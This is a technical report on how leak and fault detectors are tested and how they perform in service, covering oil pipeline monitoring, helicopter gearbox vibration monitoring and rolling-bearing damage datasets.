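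### Drawing oil, altering readings and simulating leaks

The most realistic test is a withdrawal test, in which a crew removes oil from the line through a special connection, measures it and collects it in a tank or vacuum truck. Shaw and colleagues note that an operator can also test how the controllers react by running the test unannounced.

Shaw and colleagues wrote that a leak downstream of a pump station has little effect on flows and pressures near the station. API/AOPL disputed this, citing operators' experience with withdrawal tests. Shaw and colleagues maintained their view for systems that monitor pressure alone, because the pump's controls will restore the pressure and hide the leak. This disagreement is easy to investigate by withdrawing oil at several distances from a station and running the detector with and without flow readings.

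But the crew can draw oil only where there is a connection, and only as fast as the equipment can take it. A test at one valve gives little evidence of whether the detector would catch a leak 30 miles away or a full rupture.

In a cheaper test, called an overlay, engineers change the readings in SCADA or the factors that convert a meter's signal into a volume. On the example line, reducing the outlet reading by 2% creates an apparent loss of 400 barrels a day. This checks whether the balance calculation and its alarm work, but a test that alters only the meter data could wrongly fail a pressure-based detector or miss a defect in it.

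Engineers can also simulate a leak by feeding the software readings from a hydraulic model of a leaking line. The model can include a full rupture, and controllers can practise with it on a training simulator. But some CPM software contains its own hydraulic model. If both models share assumptions about friction, temperature or the oil's properties, the test will not reveal errors in those assumptions. Shaw and colleagues describe simulated testing as far less expensive than withdrawing oil, but less reliable.

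### What the rules require

The main US standard is API Recommended Practice 1130, which covers CPM on liquid pipelines. A 1998 federal rule, PHMSA's *Pipeline Safety*, required operators to use it in designing, operating and testing their software. The current requirement, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 49.195.444 Leak detection*, is that each CPM system on a hazardous-liquid line must comply with API 1130 in its operation, maintenance, testing, record keeping and staff training. This provision sets no test interval, but Shaw and colleagues give the federal requirement as at least one test every five years.

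API 1130 calls for testing a system's performance when it is new, after significant changes, and periodically. It lists four measures: reliability, sensitivity, accuracy and robustness. API published a new edition in April 2022 (Liddar, 2022, *Updated Pipeline Standards Advance Effective Leak Detection*). In the edition that Shaw and colleagues reviewed, operators had to determine the detectable leak size for each system, because no single figure suits every pipeline.

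Canada's standard, CSA Z662, is more specific. It calls for a yearly test, preferably by removing liquid from the line, and limits the uncertainty in measured receipts and deliveries to 5% over five minutes, 2% over a week and 1% over a month. For a line carrying 20,000 barrels a day, even the monthly limit allows an uncertainty of 6,000 barrels in 30 days. German rules require two independent methods, based on different physical principles, for steady operation. At least one must also work while the flow is changing, and operators need further systems to detect leaks in a line at rest and small, creeping leaks.

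A US rule for underground fuel tanks is a possible model for a numerical requirement on pipelines. A tightness test on a tank or its piping must be able to detect a leak of 0.1 gallons an hour, with at least a 95% probability of detection and at most a 5% probability of a false alarm. The example pipeline's limit of 200 barrels a day is 350 gallons an hour, which is 3,500 times the tank limit. Finding a leak in a closed tank is much easier than finding one in a long line with oil moving through it, so pipeline systems could not detect leaks as small as 0.1 gallons an hour. Regulators could still require operators to state a leak size, a detection rate and a false alarm rate together.

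Testing every five years also produces very little evidence about the detection rate. By the sample-size formula for tests without a miss, one detected withdrawal shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is above 5%. Showing that it is above 90% requires 29 withdrawals, all detected, which would take 145 years at one every five years. Once a crew has set up the equipment, it could make several withdrawals of different sizes and at different flow rates for much less than the cost of repeating the whole exercise.

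### Who found the spills

Shaw and colleagues counted 766 hazardous-liquid incidents. They concentrated on 197 onshore releases along the right-of-way, the strip of land containing the pipeline, because staff can more easily inspect equipment on company sites. They separately examined 28 releases from the pipe wall or its seam that were each larger than the average for that kind of release, 29,230 gallons. The table shows who or what first identified each release.

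| First identified by | All 197 releases | 28 large releases |
|---|---|---|
| CPM or SCADA | 23 (12%) | 11 (39%) |
| Controller | 10 (5%) | 2 (7%) |
| Patrols, local staff and contractors | 52 (26%) | 7 (25%) |
| Public or emergency responders | 59 (30%) | 8 (29%) |
| Third party that caused the damage | 11 (6%) | 0 |
| Pressure test or other means | 10 (5%) | 0 |
| No answer | 32 (16%) | 0 |

The control room, meaning the controllers and their systems together, was the first to detect the spill in 33 of 197 cases (17%), or 20% if the 32 reports without an answer are excluded. The form combines CPM and SCADA in one answer, so it doesn't show how often CPM alone was first.

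The form also records whether each system assisted in detecting the release. CPM did so in 17 of the 86 cases in which it was working, or 20%, and SCADA in 43 of 152, or 28%. These figures differ in meaning from those in the table because a system can assist without being first to detect the release. For example, if a farmer telephones about oil in a field while a controller is studying a suspicious imbalance, the software has assisted but the farmer was first. Shaw and colleagues blur this distinction in their summary by calling CPM the "leak identifier" in those 17 cases.

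Both measures are better for large releases. CPM assisted in 7 of the 16 large cases in which it was working, and SCADA in 19 of 28. The CPM figure is imprecise because there are so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 70%. Among the 169 remaining releases, CPM or SCADA was first to identify the release in only 12, or 7%. The 28 large releases account for 90% of the oil and other liquids lost in the 132 releases from pipe walls and seams, so a count of spills makes the control room look less useful than it is. Even so, somebody outside the control room was first to identify 15 of the 28.

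The reports cannot provide a detection rate for all leaks, since they include only leaks that somebody found. They also do not record false alarms. They give the total volume of each release but not its rate, and a pinhole that drips for months can lose as much as a large hole does in an hour. The reports therefore do not show which leaks were fast enough for the software to detect.

### The industry's objections

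API/AOPL argued that the study should have removed minor spills at the start. Companies don't have to answer the questions about software for releases below five barrels that cause no serious harm, so some of the blanks were not due to poor reporting. The contractors replied that including these spills had a negligible effect on their summary, but added an explanation to the final report. They are largely right about first identification by the control room, since dropping every blank only raises its share from 17% to 20%.

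The associations also complained that the draft reported figures of 12% for all releases and 39% for large ones without pointing out the contrast. According to PHMSA, the contractors replied that their task was to present data and that readers could see the difference themselves. The industry has the better case here, because anyone who quotes only the 12% will underestimate how well control rooms detect the spills that do the most damage.

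Their most important objection was that the study had not established why CPM missed so many releases. They argued that without knowing the reasons, nobody could conclude that adding more systems would help. The contractors replied that they did not understand the remark or see a specific request for a change. But the remedy depends on the reason for the miss, since better meters might find a small leak, while a missed alarm calls for different procedures in the control room.

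After reviewing the study's case histories, API/AOPL offered their own explanation, that leak-detection systems had already caught these releases or that they were pinhole leaks presumably too small for such systems to find. At least one case fits neither description. A crack several inches long in an 8-inch line released 137,886 gallons of propane, and neither SCADA nor CPM helped detect it, although both were working. The control room had a lower-than-expected pressure reading about two minutes before a member of the public called the emergency services, but the controller did not recognise it as a sign of a possible leak.

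### Why a tested system misses real leaks

For CPM to help with a leak, the line must have working software, the leak must be large enough, the software must raise an alarm, and the staff must act on it. The share of leaks it helps to detect is therefore

*D* = *c* × *s* × *a* × *r*,

where *c* is the share of leaks on lines with working CPM, *s* is the share of those large enough to detect, *a* is the share of the large enough leaks that set off an alarm, and *r* is the share of those alarms that staff act on.

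Of the 165 reports with an answer to the question, 86 involved working CPM, which makes *c* about 52%. The product of the other three factors is 17 out of 86, or 20%. Many combinations could produce that figure, such as 30% of leaks being large enough, 95% of those setting off an alarm, and staff acting on 70% of the alarms. A withdrawal test with a leak above the limit and a crew expecting it measures only *a*, so an excellent test result and a poor field record can both be correct.

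**Small leaks.** A corrosion pinhole in a fuel pipeline in Hammond, Indiana, released 38,640 gallons (920 barrels). Neither SCADA nor CPM had detected the leak when an emergency responder smelled fuel in a sewer drain. A leak just below the example line's detection limit of 200 barrels a day would lose that much in less than five days.

On a Chevron line near Salt Lake City, oil ran downhill without completely filling the pipe, and in normal operation the meters could show a gain for hours and then a loss for hours. In June 2010, during a period of storms, an electrical discharge burned a hole about half an inch wide in the pipe. The meters showed a loss, but the pressure downstream was rising, and the controller had also begun switching to a heavier crude, which could also explain the imbalance. He kept the line running, and an emergency responder found the oil. The line had no computational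 pipeline monitoring (CPM), but a balance calculation would have had to use the same confusing readings. A withdrawal test on a full line in steady flow would not show whether the calculation could detect a leak from such readings.

CPM software was absent in 78 of the 197 cases. Only one of the 22 releases from gathering lines, which carry oil from wells to larger pipelines, involved a line with CPM, and the control room was not the first to identify any of the 22. These 2010–2012 figures are a poor guide to how many lines have leak detection today, because the rules have changed. Hernandez (2025), in *Leak Detection & Computational Pipeline Monitoring (CPM)*, a presentation from the Texas pipeline regulator, says that all hazardous-liquid lines now need an effective leak-detection system. Lines built before October 2019 had until October 2024 to comply. The system need not be CPM, and CustomsMobile's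 *49 CFR 195.134* lists an exception for offshore and regulated rural gathering lines.

Most leak alarms have another cause, such as a valve movement, a faulty meter or a lost data connection. The study's figures show 197 releases in two and a half years on about 173,000 miles of regulated pipeline, which works out at one every five or six years for a 400-mile line. If the software on that line gives one false alarm a week, its controllers will see nearly 300 false alarms for every release, even if it detects every release. API/AOPL warned that too many false alarms condition controllers to assume that the next one is false. Raising the alarm limit reduces false alarms, but in the extreme case that Shaw and colleagues describe, the software then reports only large ruptures.

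### Marshall, Michigan, 2010

The largest spill in the study came from a rupture, the easiest kind of leak to detect. In July 2010, a 30-inch Enbridge pipeline broke near Marshall, Michigan, and released 843,444 gallons of crude oil. According to Shaw and colleagues, the line was shutting down when it ruptured, and a SCADA alarm sounded at about the same moment. Controllers dismissed the alarm, and the line then stood idle for about ten hours while oil drained out.

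When the controllers restarted the pumps, more alarms sounded, and they dismissed those too. The same thing happened twice more. Seventeen hours after the rupture, they shut the line down after a member of the public reported the oil. Shaw and colleagues estimate that investigating the first alarm might have prevented up to ten hours of drainage, and that acting on the alarms at restart might have prevented up to seven hours of pumping at almost full capacity.

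CPM probably gave little help, because operators often ignore it or widen its limits during a start-up or shutdown, when changes in the amount of oil stored in the line make the balance unreliable. The SCADA alarms worked, but the company reported that neither system assisted in detecting the release. The Marshall spill therefore counts as a miss in the field record, although a test that checked only whether an alarm sounded would have counted it as a success.

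A quick response would not have prevented a spill altogether. When another Enbridge line ruptured in 2010, the controller acted on a low-pressure alarm and shut the line down within four minutes. The line still lost 158,928 gallons, partly because the valves that isolated the break were nearly 42 miles apart.

API/AOPL wrote that the controller is the true leak detector, since no system in use acts entirely on its own. Tests should therefore include the controllers. A pipeline operator could withdraw oil during a start-up without warning the controllers, or run a simulated rupture on the training system when they expect a routine exercise. In either test, it would record the time from the start of the leak to the order to close the valves. Shaw and colleagues report that better procedures set a time limit for investigating an alarm, after which the controller must shut the line down unless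 there is a definite explanation other than a leak. An unannounced test can show whether controllers follow that rule when stopping the line would cost the company money.

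## Helicopter gearboxes: deliberately damaged parts and failures in flight

Unlike a small pipeline leak, a cracked gear can't be staged safely in normal service, so engineers damage helicopter gearboxes on test rigs. The UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) and its partners began a programme of these tests in 1991, and the CAA later tried a machine-learning detector on a fleet of working helicopters. Analysts found both cracked gears in one pair of blind rig tests. But in two North Sea accidents, in 2009 and 2016, a gear broke apart with no warning in its vibration data.

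A helicopter has no spare for its main gearbox, which carries power from the engines to the rotor. According to the CAA's *Helicopter Health Monitoring* (1993), large helicopters in the late 1980s had fatal accidents with technical causes at about 30 times the rate of large jets. A review panel had identified the rotors and transmission as the main source of single failures that could bring a helicopter down.

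### From vibration to an alert

Accelerometers on the gearbox casing pick up the vibration of many gears and shafts at once. To isolate one shaft, the software uses a signal that marks each turn of that shaft to cut the recording into pieces one turn long, then averages the pieces. Vibration that repeats on every turn remains, while vibration from shafts turning at other speeds mostly cancels out. One accelerometer can monitor several gears, because the software can repeat the averaging on the same recording for each shaft's speed.

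The software then reduces each average to several numbers called condition indicators. One measures the vibration at the shaft's turning speed, which usually gets stronger when the shaft is out of balance. Another measures the vibration at the meshing frequency, which is the number of teeth on a gear multiplied by its turning speed. For a 20-tooth gear that turns 50 times a second, the meshing frequency is 1,000 times a second. Other indicators measure how spiky the signal is, since a damaged tooth can cause a brief disturbance once per turn.

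A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) compares the indicators with alarm limits. The CAA's *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012) describes the HUMS on Bristow Helicopters' Super Puma fleet. It calculated each gearbox's limits from a small number of that gearbox's readings, and staff normally had it recalculate them after investigating an alert. This allows for differences between gearboxes, but if a gearbox has had a defect since assembly, the system will set its limits too high and lose sensitivity to further damage.

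### Two cracked gears on a test rig

Between 1987 and 1991, two operators flew about 4,000 hours with early monitoring systems. Those trials tested whether the equipment was practical but, according to the CAA, not whether it could identify defects. The seeded-fault programme was meant to test that and to measure how fast defects grow. Westland Helicopters tested main gearboxes from the Sikorsky S61, and Eurocopter tested gearboxes from the Super Puma.

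For the S61 tests, Westland connected two gearboxes in a loop, so that each drove the other. Twisting the loop put the gears under full load, while the motor only had to overcome friction. Eleven accelerometers monitored 14 gears, with at least three monitoring each gear. Westland damaged one gear before each of two tests and sent the measurements to another company, MJA Dynamics, without revealing which gear it had damaged. *Intelligent Management of Helicopter HUMS Data* (Azzam and Harrison, 1999) reports the results.

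In the first test, Westland used an electric spark to cut a notch at the root of a tooth on gear 4. The notch grew into a crack, which by the twelfth measurement had reached the web (the disc between the gear's rim and its shaft). The analysts knew that the first five measurements counted as healthy. They treated each measurement as a point in a space with one axis per indicator, grouped the healthy points into clusters, and calculated how far the later points lay from those clusters.

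They tried three rules for picking out the damaged gear. Average distance from the healthy clusters pointed to gear 4. The largest movement away from any one cluster pointed to gear 5 or gear 7, mainly because of a few outlying readings. After the CAA advised them to emphasize trends more, they looked for steady movement and found that only gear 4 was moving away from every cluster. They identified the right gear without being told which one it was, but they knew that there was a fault to find, which a detector in service must first determine.

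The warning came fairly late. One accelerometer gave a consistent indication from the ninth measurement, and three others confirmed it only at the twelfth. Nine of the 19 readings that met the criteria for abnormal movement came from undamaged gears, most of them on shafts that mesh with gear 4's shaft.

The second test is more informative because the analysts first applied the settings from the first test unchanged. All four accelerometers for gear 13, the damaged gear, indicated a fault, but only at the last of the eight measurements taken after the damage began. One of them had given a marginal indication two measurements earlier. The analysts then compared each gear with its own healthy readings, added two indicators and adjusted the thresholds. Gear 13 now stood out from the second of the eight measurements onward, though six other gears also gave alerts at some point. The analysts still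 did not know which gear was damaged, but they had chosen the new thresholds after seeing the data. The late detection is therefore the better guide to how the method would have handled an unfamiliar crack.

Oil samples helped detect only one of the two faults. In the first test, iron and zinc in the oil rose about as fast as expected from ordinary wear, because the crack shed no detectable metal. In the second test, copper appeared in the oil from the second measurement after the damage began, and a copper-based part next to gear 13 turned out to be badly worn.

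Azzam and Harrison also describe a classifier that drew boundaries around the faulty readings. For the first crack, it recognised 6 of 30 later faulty readings and raised one false alarm among 108 readings in all. For the second, the boundaries for individual accelerometers captured none of the later readings, although many lay just outside. When the analysts loosened the boundaries, the share captured rose to between 57% and 100% for three accelerometers but stayed at zero for the fourth. The analysts made this change because the classifier had failed on those readings, so the readings were no longer unseen test data. They also came from the same crack in the same gearbox as the earlier ones, so even a perfect score would not show that the classifier could recognise another crack.

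Finding two cracks out of two supports only a lower bound of 22% on the detection rate. The tests were more useful for showing how monitoring could go wrong. The CAA concluded from the S61 and Super Puma programmes that analysts looking back could nearly always see a defect in data recorded before any indicator crossed its limit. It also found that indicators reacted to damage in unexpected ways and that some fell as the damage grew. One of the most useful indicators for the crack in gear 4 measured how strongly the regular meshing vibration dominates the signal, and the analysts would not necessarily have expected that measure to respond to such a fault.

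### A model of normal vibration

In 2002, a Super Puma's gearbox triggered a warning of metal chips in the oil. Mechanics removed the gearbox and found a large crack in the bevel pinion, a gear that helps turn the drive through an angle. Such a crack does not normally shed metal, but by luck a secondary crack had released a fragment. Several vibration indicators had been drifting, yet none had triggered an alert.

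The CAA responded by commissioning GE Aviation to build an anomaly detector using data from Bristow's 15 Super Pumas. GE modelled 35 gears, shafts and other components separately. For most of them, it put eight indicators in one model and two in another, to reduce the risk that one indicator would mask another. Each model had two versions. One used the indicators' actual values, and the other subtracted the median of the component's own history, which made it sensitive to change.

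The models describe normal behaviour as a mixture of overlapping clusters:

*p*(*x*) = *w*₁*N*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*N*₂(*x*) + … + *wₖNₖ*(*x*),

where *x* is the set of indicators from one measurement, each *N* is a bell-shaped distribution with its own centre and spread, and the weights *w* add up to 1. A reading with a low *p* fits the model poorly. GE turned this into a fitness score, which falls as the fit gets worse.

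Combining indicators can reveal a fault that no single indicator shows. Suppose two indicators normally rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. If one is 1.5 standard deviations high and the other 1.5 low, each looks ordinary on its own chart. But if the pair follows a normal distribution, only about one healthy reading in six billion would be that unusual.

The training data posed a harder problem, since nobody could guarantee that the fleet's records were free of faults. An ordinary mixture model would fit a cluster to any large group of faulty readings and treat them as normal. GE therefore fitted more clusters than it needed and checked how well each one described gearboxes in general rather than one gearbox in one aircraft. It then removed the least general clusters until it reached a set percentage. GE would normally have used 1% or 2%, but it chose 8% because so many of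 the fleet's sensors and cables had given bad readings.

This method relies on faults being rare and different from one another. The CAA acknowledges that if bad data become common enough, the model will class them as normal. Removing clusters could also discard healthy but unusual behaviour and cause false alarms, though GE did not expect this when there was plenty of normal data.

In the first trial, the detector raised an alert when three of the last four scores were beyond the limit. For the second trial, GE converted the scores into a "probability of anomaly" between 0 and 1. It generated artificial extreme readings from the model of normal behaviour and used their scores to set the scale. The calculation used no fault data, so a value of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the gearbox is damaged.

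### One historical crack

The main test before the trials used data on the cracked bevel pinion from another operator's helicopter of the same type. Of eight indicators, only one looked unusual compared with the fleet, and it had already been high before the failure. The combined score was much clearer. The version that tracks change crossed its limit about 40 hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. After GE rebuilt the models, the version that uses actual values crossed its limit at about the same point in the data.

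This was a real fault that the existing system had missed, so the result is more convincing than one obtained by injecting an alarm value. But it was a single crack, the one that had prompted the project. GE could check each new version of the detector against it, so the result does not show how the detector would perform on a crack its designers had never studied.

The rig tests were an obvious source of further cases. GE had its own results from the damaged Super Puma gearboxes, but they were based on different indicators from those in Bristow's system and would have been difficult to relate to the fleet data. Test engineers can avoid this problem by keeping the raw vibration recordings, so that others can calculate the indicators a later detector needs.

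### Two trials in service

Bristow used the detector for six months in 2006, and then an improved version for most of 2008. Software sent the fleet's data from Aberdeen to GE in Southampton every night. The table compares the detector's alerts with those of the existing system.

| | 2006 trial | 2008 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Flight hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing system | 1,381 | 1,749 |
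| Alerts from the anomaly detector | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Anomaly alerts per 100 flight hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |

The 2008 figure for the existing system is a raw count, and a new filter could reduce the number that staff saw. The anomaly detector produced 1,509 alerts, more than four a day across the fleet. Raising its limit from 0.90 to 0.98 would have cut them to 587, or fewer than two a day.

CAA also presents 15 example cases from the first trial, and another 15 from the second trial and the year before it. One case in each column of the table below appears under two headings.

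| Outcome | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Only the anomaly detector found the fault | 6 | 1 |
| Both systems found the fault | 4 | 9 |
| Only the existing system found the fault | 1 | 0 |
| The existing system gave a false or early alert | 1 | 1 |
| The anomaly detector gave a false or early alert | 2 | 1 |
| Nobody established the cause | 2 | 4 |

In the first set, five of the six faults that only the anomaly detector found were in the monitoring equipment. Finding these is worthwhile because a broken sensor can hide a real fault, but it is little evidence that the detector can find cracked gears. The sixth was a possible gearbox fault. Bristow later removed that gearbox because of metal in the oil, but nobody identified the source of the metal.

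The detector's one acknowledged miss was damage to three hinge bearings in a tail rotor. The existing system had raised an alert based on vibration at the shaft's turning speed. The new detector combined that indicator with seven others, which may have diluted its effect. GE added a model that used only two shaft indicators, and it gave clear alerts on the same data. The change makes sense, but GE had now used this case to design the detector, so the case was no longer an independent test of it.

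One of the false alerts shows the drawback of modelling combinations of indicators. A gearbox input shaft set off alerts for a long time, although every indicator was within the fleet's usual range, because its overall vibration was higher than normal for the strength of its meshing vibration. Nobody found a reason, and the engineers decided no action was necessary. In another case, a gear's meshing vibration was abnormally weak from the start of monitoring, then rose to a normal level over about a month, again for no known reason.

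These cases cannot provide a detection rate. GE chose them to illustrate the detector's performance, and it counted an indication as correct if the operator decided maintenance was necessary and the readings then returned to normal. Replacing a gearbox can disturb a loose cable or change how parts fit together, so normal readings afterwards do not prove the old gearbox was damaged. Bristow asked for reports on the condition of several dismantled gearboxes but received none in either trial. Without them, nobody could say how many of the roughly 3,000 anomaly alerts were false, or how many faults both systems had missed. The stricter limit would have kept 14 of the 15 cases in the second set, but someone had already noticed those cases.

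### Three tail-rotor failures

GE then applied the method to tail rotors in *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012), a study for the CAA that drew on three real failures. In one, a tail-rotor blade broke on a Canadian military Bell 412. The other two were on Super Pumas. One involved the pitch-change spider, which helps set the angle of the blades, and the other involved a retainer in one of the hinges that let the blades flap.

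The study ranked aircraft by their lowest fitness scores. This is sensible when there is only one failure of each kind, because it shows whether the failed aircraft stands out from the fleet without requiring an alarm limit. But the result also depends on how many models the engineers try. For the Bell 412, the study examined vibration at one to nine times the rotor's speed in two directions, which gave 18 indicators. In a fleet of 80 aircraft, the failed one has a one in 80 chance of ranking first on an indicator that contains no information about the fault. With 18 such indicators, if they are independent, it has about a one in five chance of ranking first on at least one. A high rank is therefore stronger evidence if the engineers chose the indicator before looking at the failed aircraft.

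The study also matched alerts from Bristow's fleet with maintenance records. Maintenance records provide many more events than accidents do, but they are weaker evidence. If mechanics work on a tail rotor at random times, once every ten days on average, about half of all alerts will be followed by maintenance within a week by chance. It would be better to compare the maintenance that follows alerts with the maintenance that follows randomly chosen dates.

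Even if a detector caught all three failures, the lower bound on its detection rate would be only 37%. The failures also involved three different parts, so the evidence for each part would rest on one case.

### Planet gears that broke without warning

On 1 April 2009, the Super Puma G-REDL crashed in the North Sea, killing all 16 people on board. In its 2011 report, the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch attributed the crash to a fatigue fracture in a planet gear in the main gearbox. Mechanics had found a metal particle on a chip detector 36 flight hours earlier, but no one recognised it during the checks that followed as a sign that the gear was failing. Neither the vibration monitoring nor the chip detectors gave any further indication.

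On 29 April 2016, the main rotor came off LN-OJF, a later model of Super Puma, near Turøy in Norway. All 13 people on board died. The Accident Investigation Board Norway reported in 2018 that a planet gear had again broken from fatigue. The crack began at a tiny pit in the bearing surface inside the gear and spread beneath that surface towards the teeth, shedding little metal. The board concluded that the helicopter's maintenance procedures and monitoring systems were unlikely to have detected the crack.

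Planet gears are difficult to monitor. Several identical planets, carried on a rotating frame, roll between a central gear and a fixed outer ring. Vibration from a crack in one planet must pass through moving contacts to reach an accelerometer on the casing, and its path changes as the planet travels round. The other planets produce similar vibration at the same meshing frequency. A crack beneath the bearing surface may also have little effect on how the teeth mesh until the gear is close to breaking.

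The conditions on the S61 rig were much more favourable. In the first test, the crack started at the root of a tooth, and five accelerometers monitored that gear. On Bristow's Super Pumas, a single accelerometer monitored the planet gears in both stages of the gearbox. Oil monitoring can sometimes compensate for a weak vibration signal. When Azzam and Harrison grouped oil samples from a helicopter fleet, one of the gearboxes that stood out turned out to have flaking in a planetary-stage bearing. But oil monitoring works only if the damage sheds metal, and the crack in LN-OJF shed little.

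In a foreword dated December 2011, the CAA wrote that anomaly detection would raise the effectiveness of transmission monitoring "to a satisfactory level". The evidence was the bevel pinion and the two trials, and none of the 30 published cases was a confirmed crack in a planet gear. Better analysis can extract more information from a weak signal, but it cannot recover one that does not reach the sensor. After G-REDL, engineers knew enough about this failure mode to test for it directly, by starting a crack at the bearing surface of a planet gear and running the gearbox with only the accelerometers a helicopter carries. If the crack produced no measurable change before the gear broke, operators would know they had to rely on a different design, earlier replacement or another kind of sensor.

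### A warning 4.5 flight hours before failure

On 28 December 2016, the pilots of a Sikorsky S-92 (G-WNSR) lost control of its tail rotor while landing on a North Sea platform, because a bearing in the mechanism that changes the angle of the tail-rotor blades had failed. Nobody was hurt. The first reading above the monitoring system's limit was recorded 4.5 flight hours before the failure, but maintenance staff did not identify it. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch's 2018 report attributed this to human limitations and to the way the ground software displayed the data.

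The monitor had worked but, as in the Marshall oil spill, people did not act on its warning. A fair test of the whole system would insert a recorded fault into the ground software during an ordinary shift, among the usual number of other alerts, and measure whether staff ground the helicopter. This simple use of an overlay poses no risk to an aircraft.

The short warning is a separate problem, and it would remain even if staff read every screen correctly. Suppose a helicopter flies *F* hours a day and staff review its data each night. A fault crosses the limit at a random moment during the day's flying and causes a failure *W* flight hours later. If *W* is less than *F*, the chance that the part fails before anyone reviews the data is

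1 − *W*/*F*.

If a helicopter flies five hours a day, a 4.5-hour warning leaves a 10% chance of failure before the review, and a one-hour warning leaves an 80% chance. The bevel pinion's 40 hours of warning would have allowed about eight reviews. Requiring three abnormal readings out of four uses up some of the warning time, as does any delay in transferring the data.

Short warnings also make human error more dangerous. If staff notice an alert in 80% of reviews and each review is independent, they will almost certainly notice it within eight reviews. With a warning of 4.5 hours, the chance that they notice in time is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. But someone who misreads a display on Monday may well misread it the same way on Tuesday, so eight reviews give less protection than they would if they were independent.

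Seeded tests can help measure *W*, and one of the original aims of the CAA's programme was to investigate how fast defects grow. To measure *W*, engineers need to record the flight hours between the first alert and the failure, at loads like those in service. Azzam and Harrison could report only the number of the measurement at which each crack became detectable, because Westland had not told them the time between measurements. Detection at the ninth of twelve measurements could mean a warning of several days or of less than an hour.

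### Evidence for relying on a monitor

A manufacturer or operator that wants to rely on monitoring in its safety case, for example to justify fewer inspections, must support that reliance with evidence. Aviation regulators call this reliance a credit. The CAA accepted in 1993 that nobody could quantify such a credit absolutely. It relied on engineering judgement, sound design, testing and previous service experience, and on later service to confirm the decision. In Advisory Circular 29-2C, the US Federal Aviation Administration recognises service experience, rig tests with seeded faults and trials on aircraft as direct evidence.

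Seeded tests and service experience make up for some of each other's weaknesses. On a rig, engineers know which gear is damaged, but they have few gearboxes, unusually good sensor coverage and cracks they chose themselves. A fleet provides natural faults, real flying conditions and years of data on false alarms, but the operator often doesn't know the condition of the parts. The CAA recommended introducing the new detector into service in a controlled way to validate its performance. It also wanted manufacturers and overhaul workshops to record the condition of parts reliably whenever they dismantled a gearbox.

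The most valuable records for estimating a detection rate would come from gearboxes that never set off an alert, because inspecting only those that did shows how many alerts were false but not how many faults the detector missed. Workshops already dismantle gearboxes for routine overhaul, so they could collect much of this evidence by recording any damage and comparing it with the vibration data. They would still miss faults that develop and cause a failure between overhauls, so the count also has to include accident records.

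## Rolling bearings: simulated, machined and worn damage

Small ball bearings cost far less than helicopter gearboxes, and researchers have damaged and recorded dozens of them. They have also simulated bearing faults and run bearings until they wore out, so we can check whether a detector that works on one kind of damage also works on another. In the best-known comparison, from Paderborn University, classifiers trained on machined damage correctly labelled 75% of recordings from worn bearings, while classifiers trained on other worn bearings correctly labelled 98%. But a common mistake in dividing data between training and test sets can change a score by more than this 23-point difference.

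### Impacts at a calculable rate

In a typical ball bearing, the inner ring turns with the shaft and the outer ring sits still in the housing. The balls roll between them on two tracks called races, and a cage keeps the balls evenly spaced. When a ball rolls over a pit in a race, the impact makes the surrounding metal vibrate briefly at its natural frequency. At constant speed the impacts come at nearly regular intervals, and their rate shows which race is damaged.

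Each ball touches the moving inner race on one side and the stationary outer race on the other, so its centre travels at half the speed of the inner race's surface. The set of balls therefore circles the shaft at less than half the shaft's speed. Multiplying by the number of balls gives the rate at which they pass a point on the outer race. The inner race is itself turning, so the balls pass a point on it at a different rate:

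outer-race impacts per second = (*Nf*/2) × (1 − (*d*/*D*) cos *θ*)

inner-race impacts per second = (*Nf*/2) × (1 + (*d*/*D*) cos *θ*)

Here *N* is the number of balls, *f* is the shaft speed in revolutions per second, *d* is the ball diameter and *D* is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. The contact angle *θ* is zero if the balls press straight outward.

The Paderborn bearings have eight balls, each 6.75 mm in diameter, on a circle 28.55 mm in diameter, so *d*/*D* is 0.236. At 1,500 turns a minute, *f* is 25 and *Nf*/2 is 100. A pit in the outer race should cause 76.4 impacts a second, and a pit in the inner race 123.6. Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues (2016), in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems*, measured 76.25 and 123.3.

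Inner-race damage is usually harder to find. The pit turns with the shaft, moving in and out of the zone where the load presses the balls against the race, so the impacts strengthen and fade once per turn. Engineers have long looked for both patterns with envelope analysis, which tracks the strength of the ringing and measures how often it peaks. The method needs no machine learning, so it is a natural baseline for any new detector.

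### A clean notch and a fatigue pit

Lessmeier and colleagues made artificial damage in three ways. An electric spark cut a trench 0.25 mm long in the direction of rolling and 1–2 mm deep, a drill made holes up to 3 mm wide, and a hand-held engraver roughened patches 1–4 mm long. The trenches and holes are easy to reproduce but have an abrupt edge between damaged and undamaged metal. The engraved patches are shallower and irregular, and look more like natural pitting.

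The natural damage came from running 108 bearings under a heavy load with thin oil, which damaged 18 of them. About 70% of the damaged spots were fatigue pits, where repeated loading had broken metal out of the surface. Most of the rest were dents from debris. Some bearings had several damaged spots, or damage on both rings. In one, the pitted area was 9.4 mm long and covered the full width of the race. Extensive damage like this tends to produce vibration across a broad range of frequencies, which is hard to separate from noise. The formula works best for small, isolated pits like those a machine tool produces.

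That badly pitted bearing had run for only 15 hours, so even the worn Paderborn bearings are a substitute for bearings damaged over years of service. The experiment in *Novel features for the detection of bearing faults in railway vehicles* (2023) included a bearing that had covered about 1.5 million km in a train and had damage to its outer race, rolling elements and cage. The machined bearing in the same experiment had a single defect about 3.5 mm wide in its outer race.

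### Training on machined damage, testing on wear

The Paderborn dataset covers 32 bearings: 6 healthy, 12 with machined damage and 14 with damage from the lifetime test. Lessmeier and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether a motor's current could reveal bearing damage without extra sensors. They also recorded vibration for comparison, and it worked better throughout. They trained seven algorithms to label each four-second recording as healthy, outer-ring damage or inner-ring damage, then took a majority vote.

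In one test, the researchers trained the algorithms on one healthy bearing and six with machined damage, then used them to label recordings from a different healthy bearing and ten worn ones. In the other, they trained the algorithms on three healthy and six worn bearings and tested them on six others, repeating this for ten different divisions of the bearings. The table shows the results for vibration.

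| Recordings labelled correctly | Trained on machined damage | Trained on worn bearings |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 20 of 20 | 400 of 400 |
| Outer-ring damage | 45 of 100 | 390 of 400 |
| Inner-ring damage | 100 of 100 | 390 of 400 |
| All | 75.0% | 98.3% |

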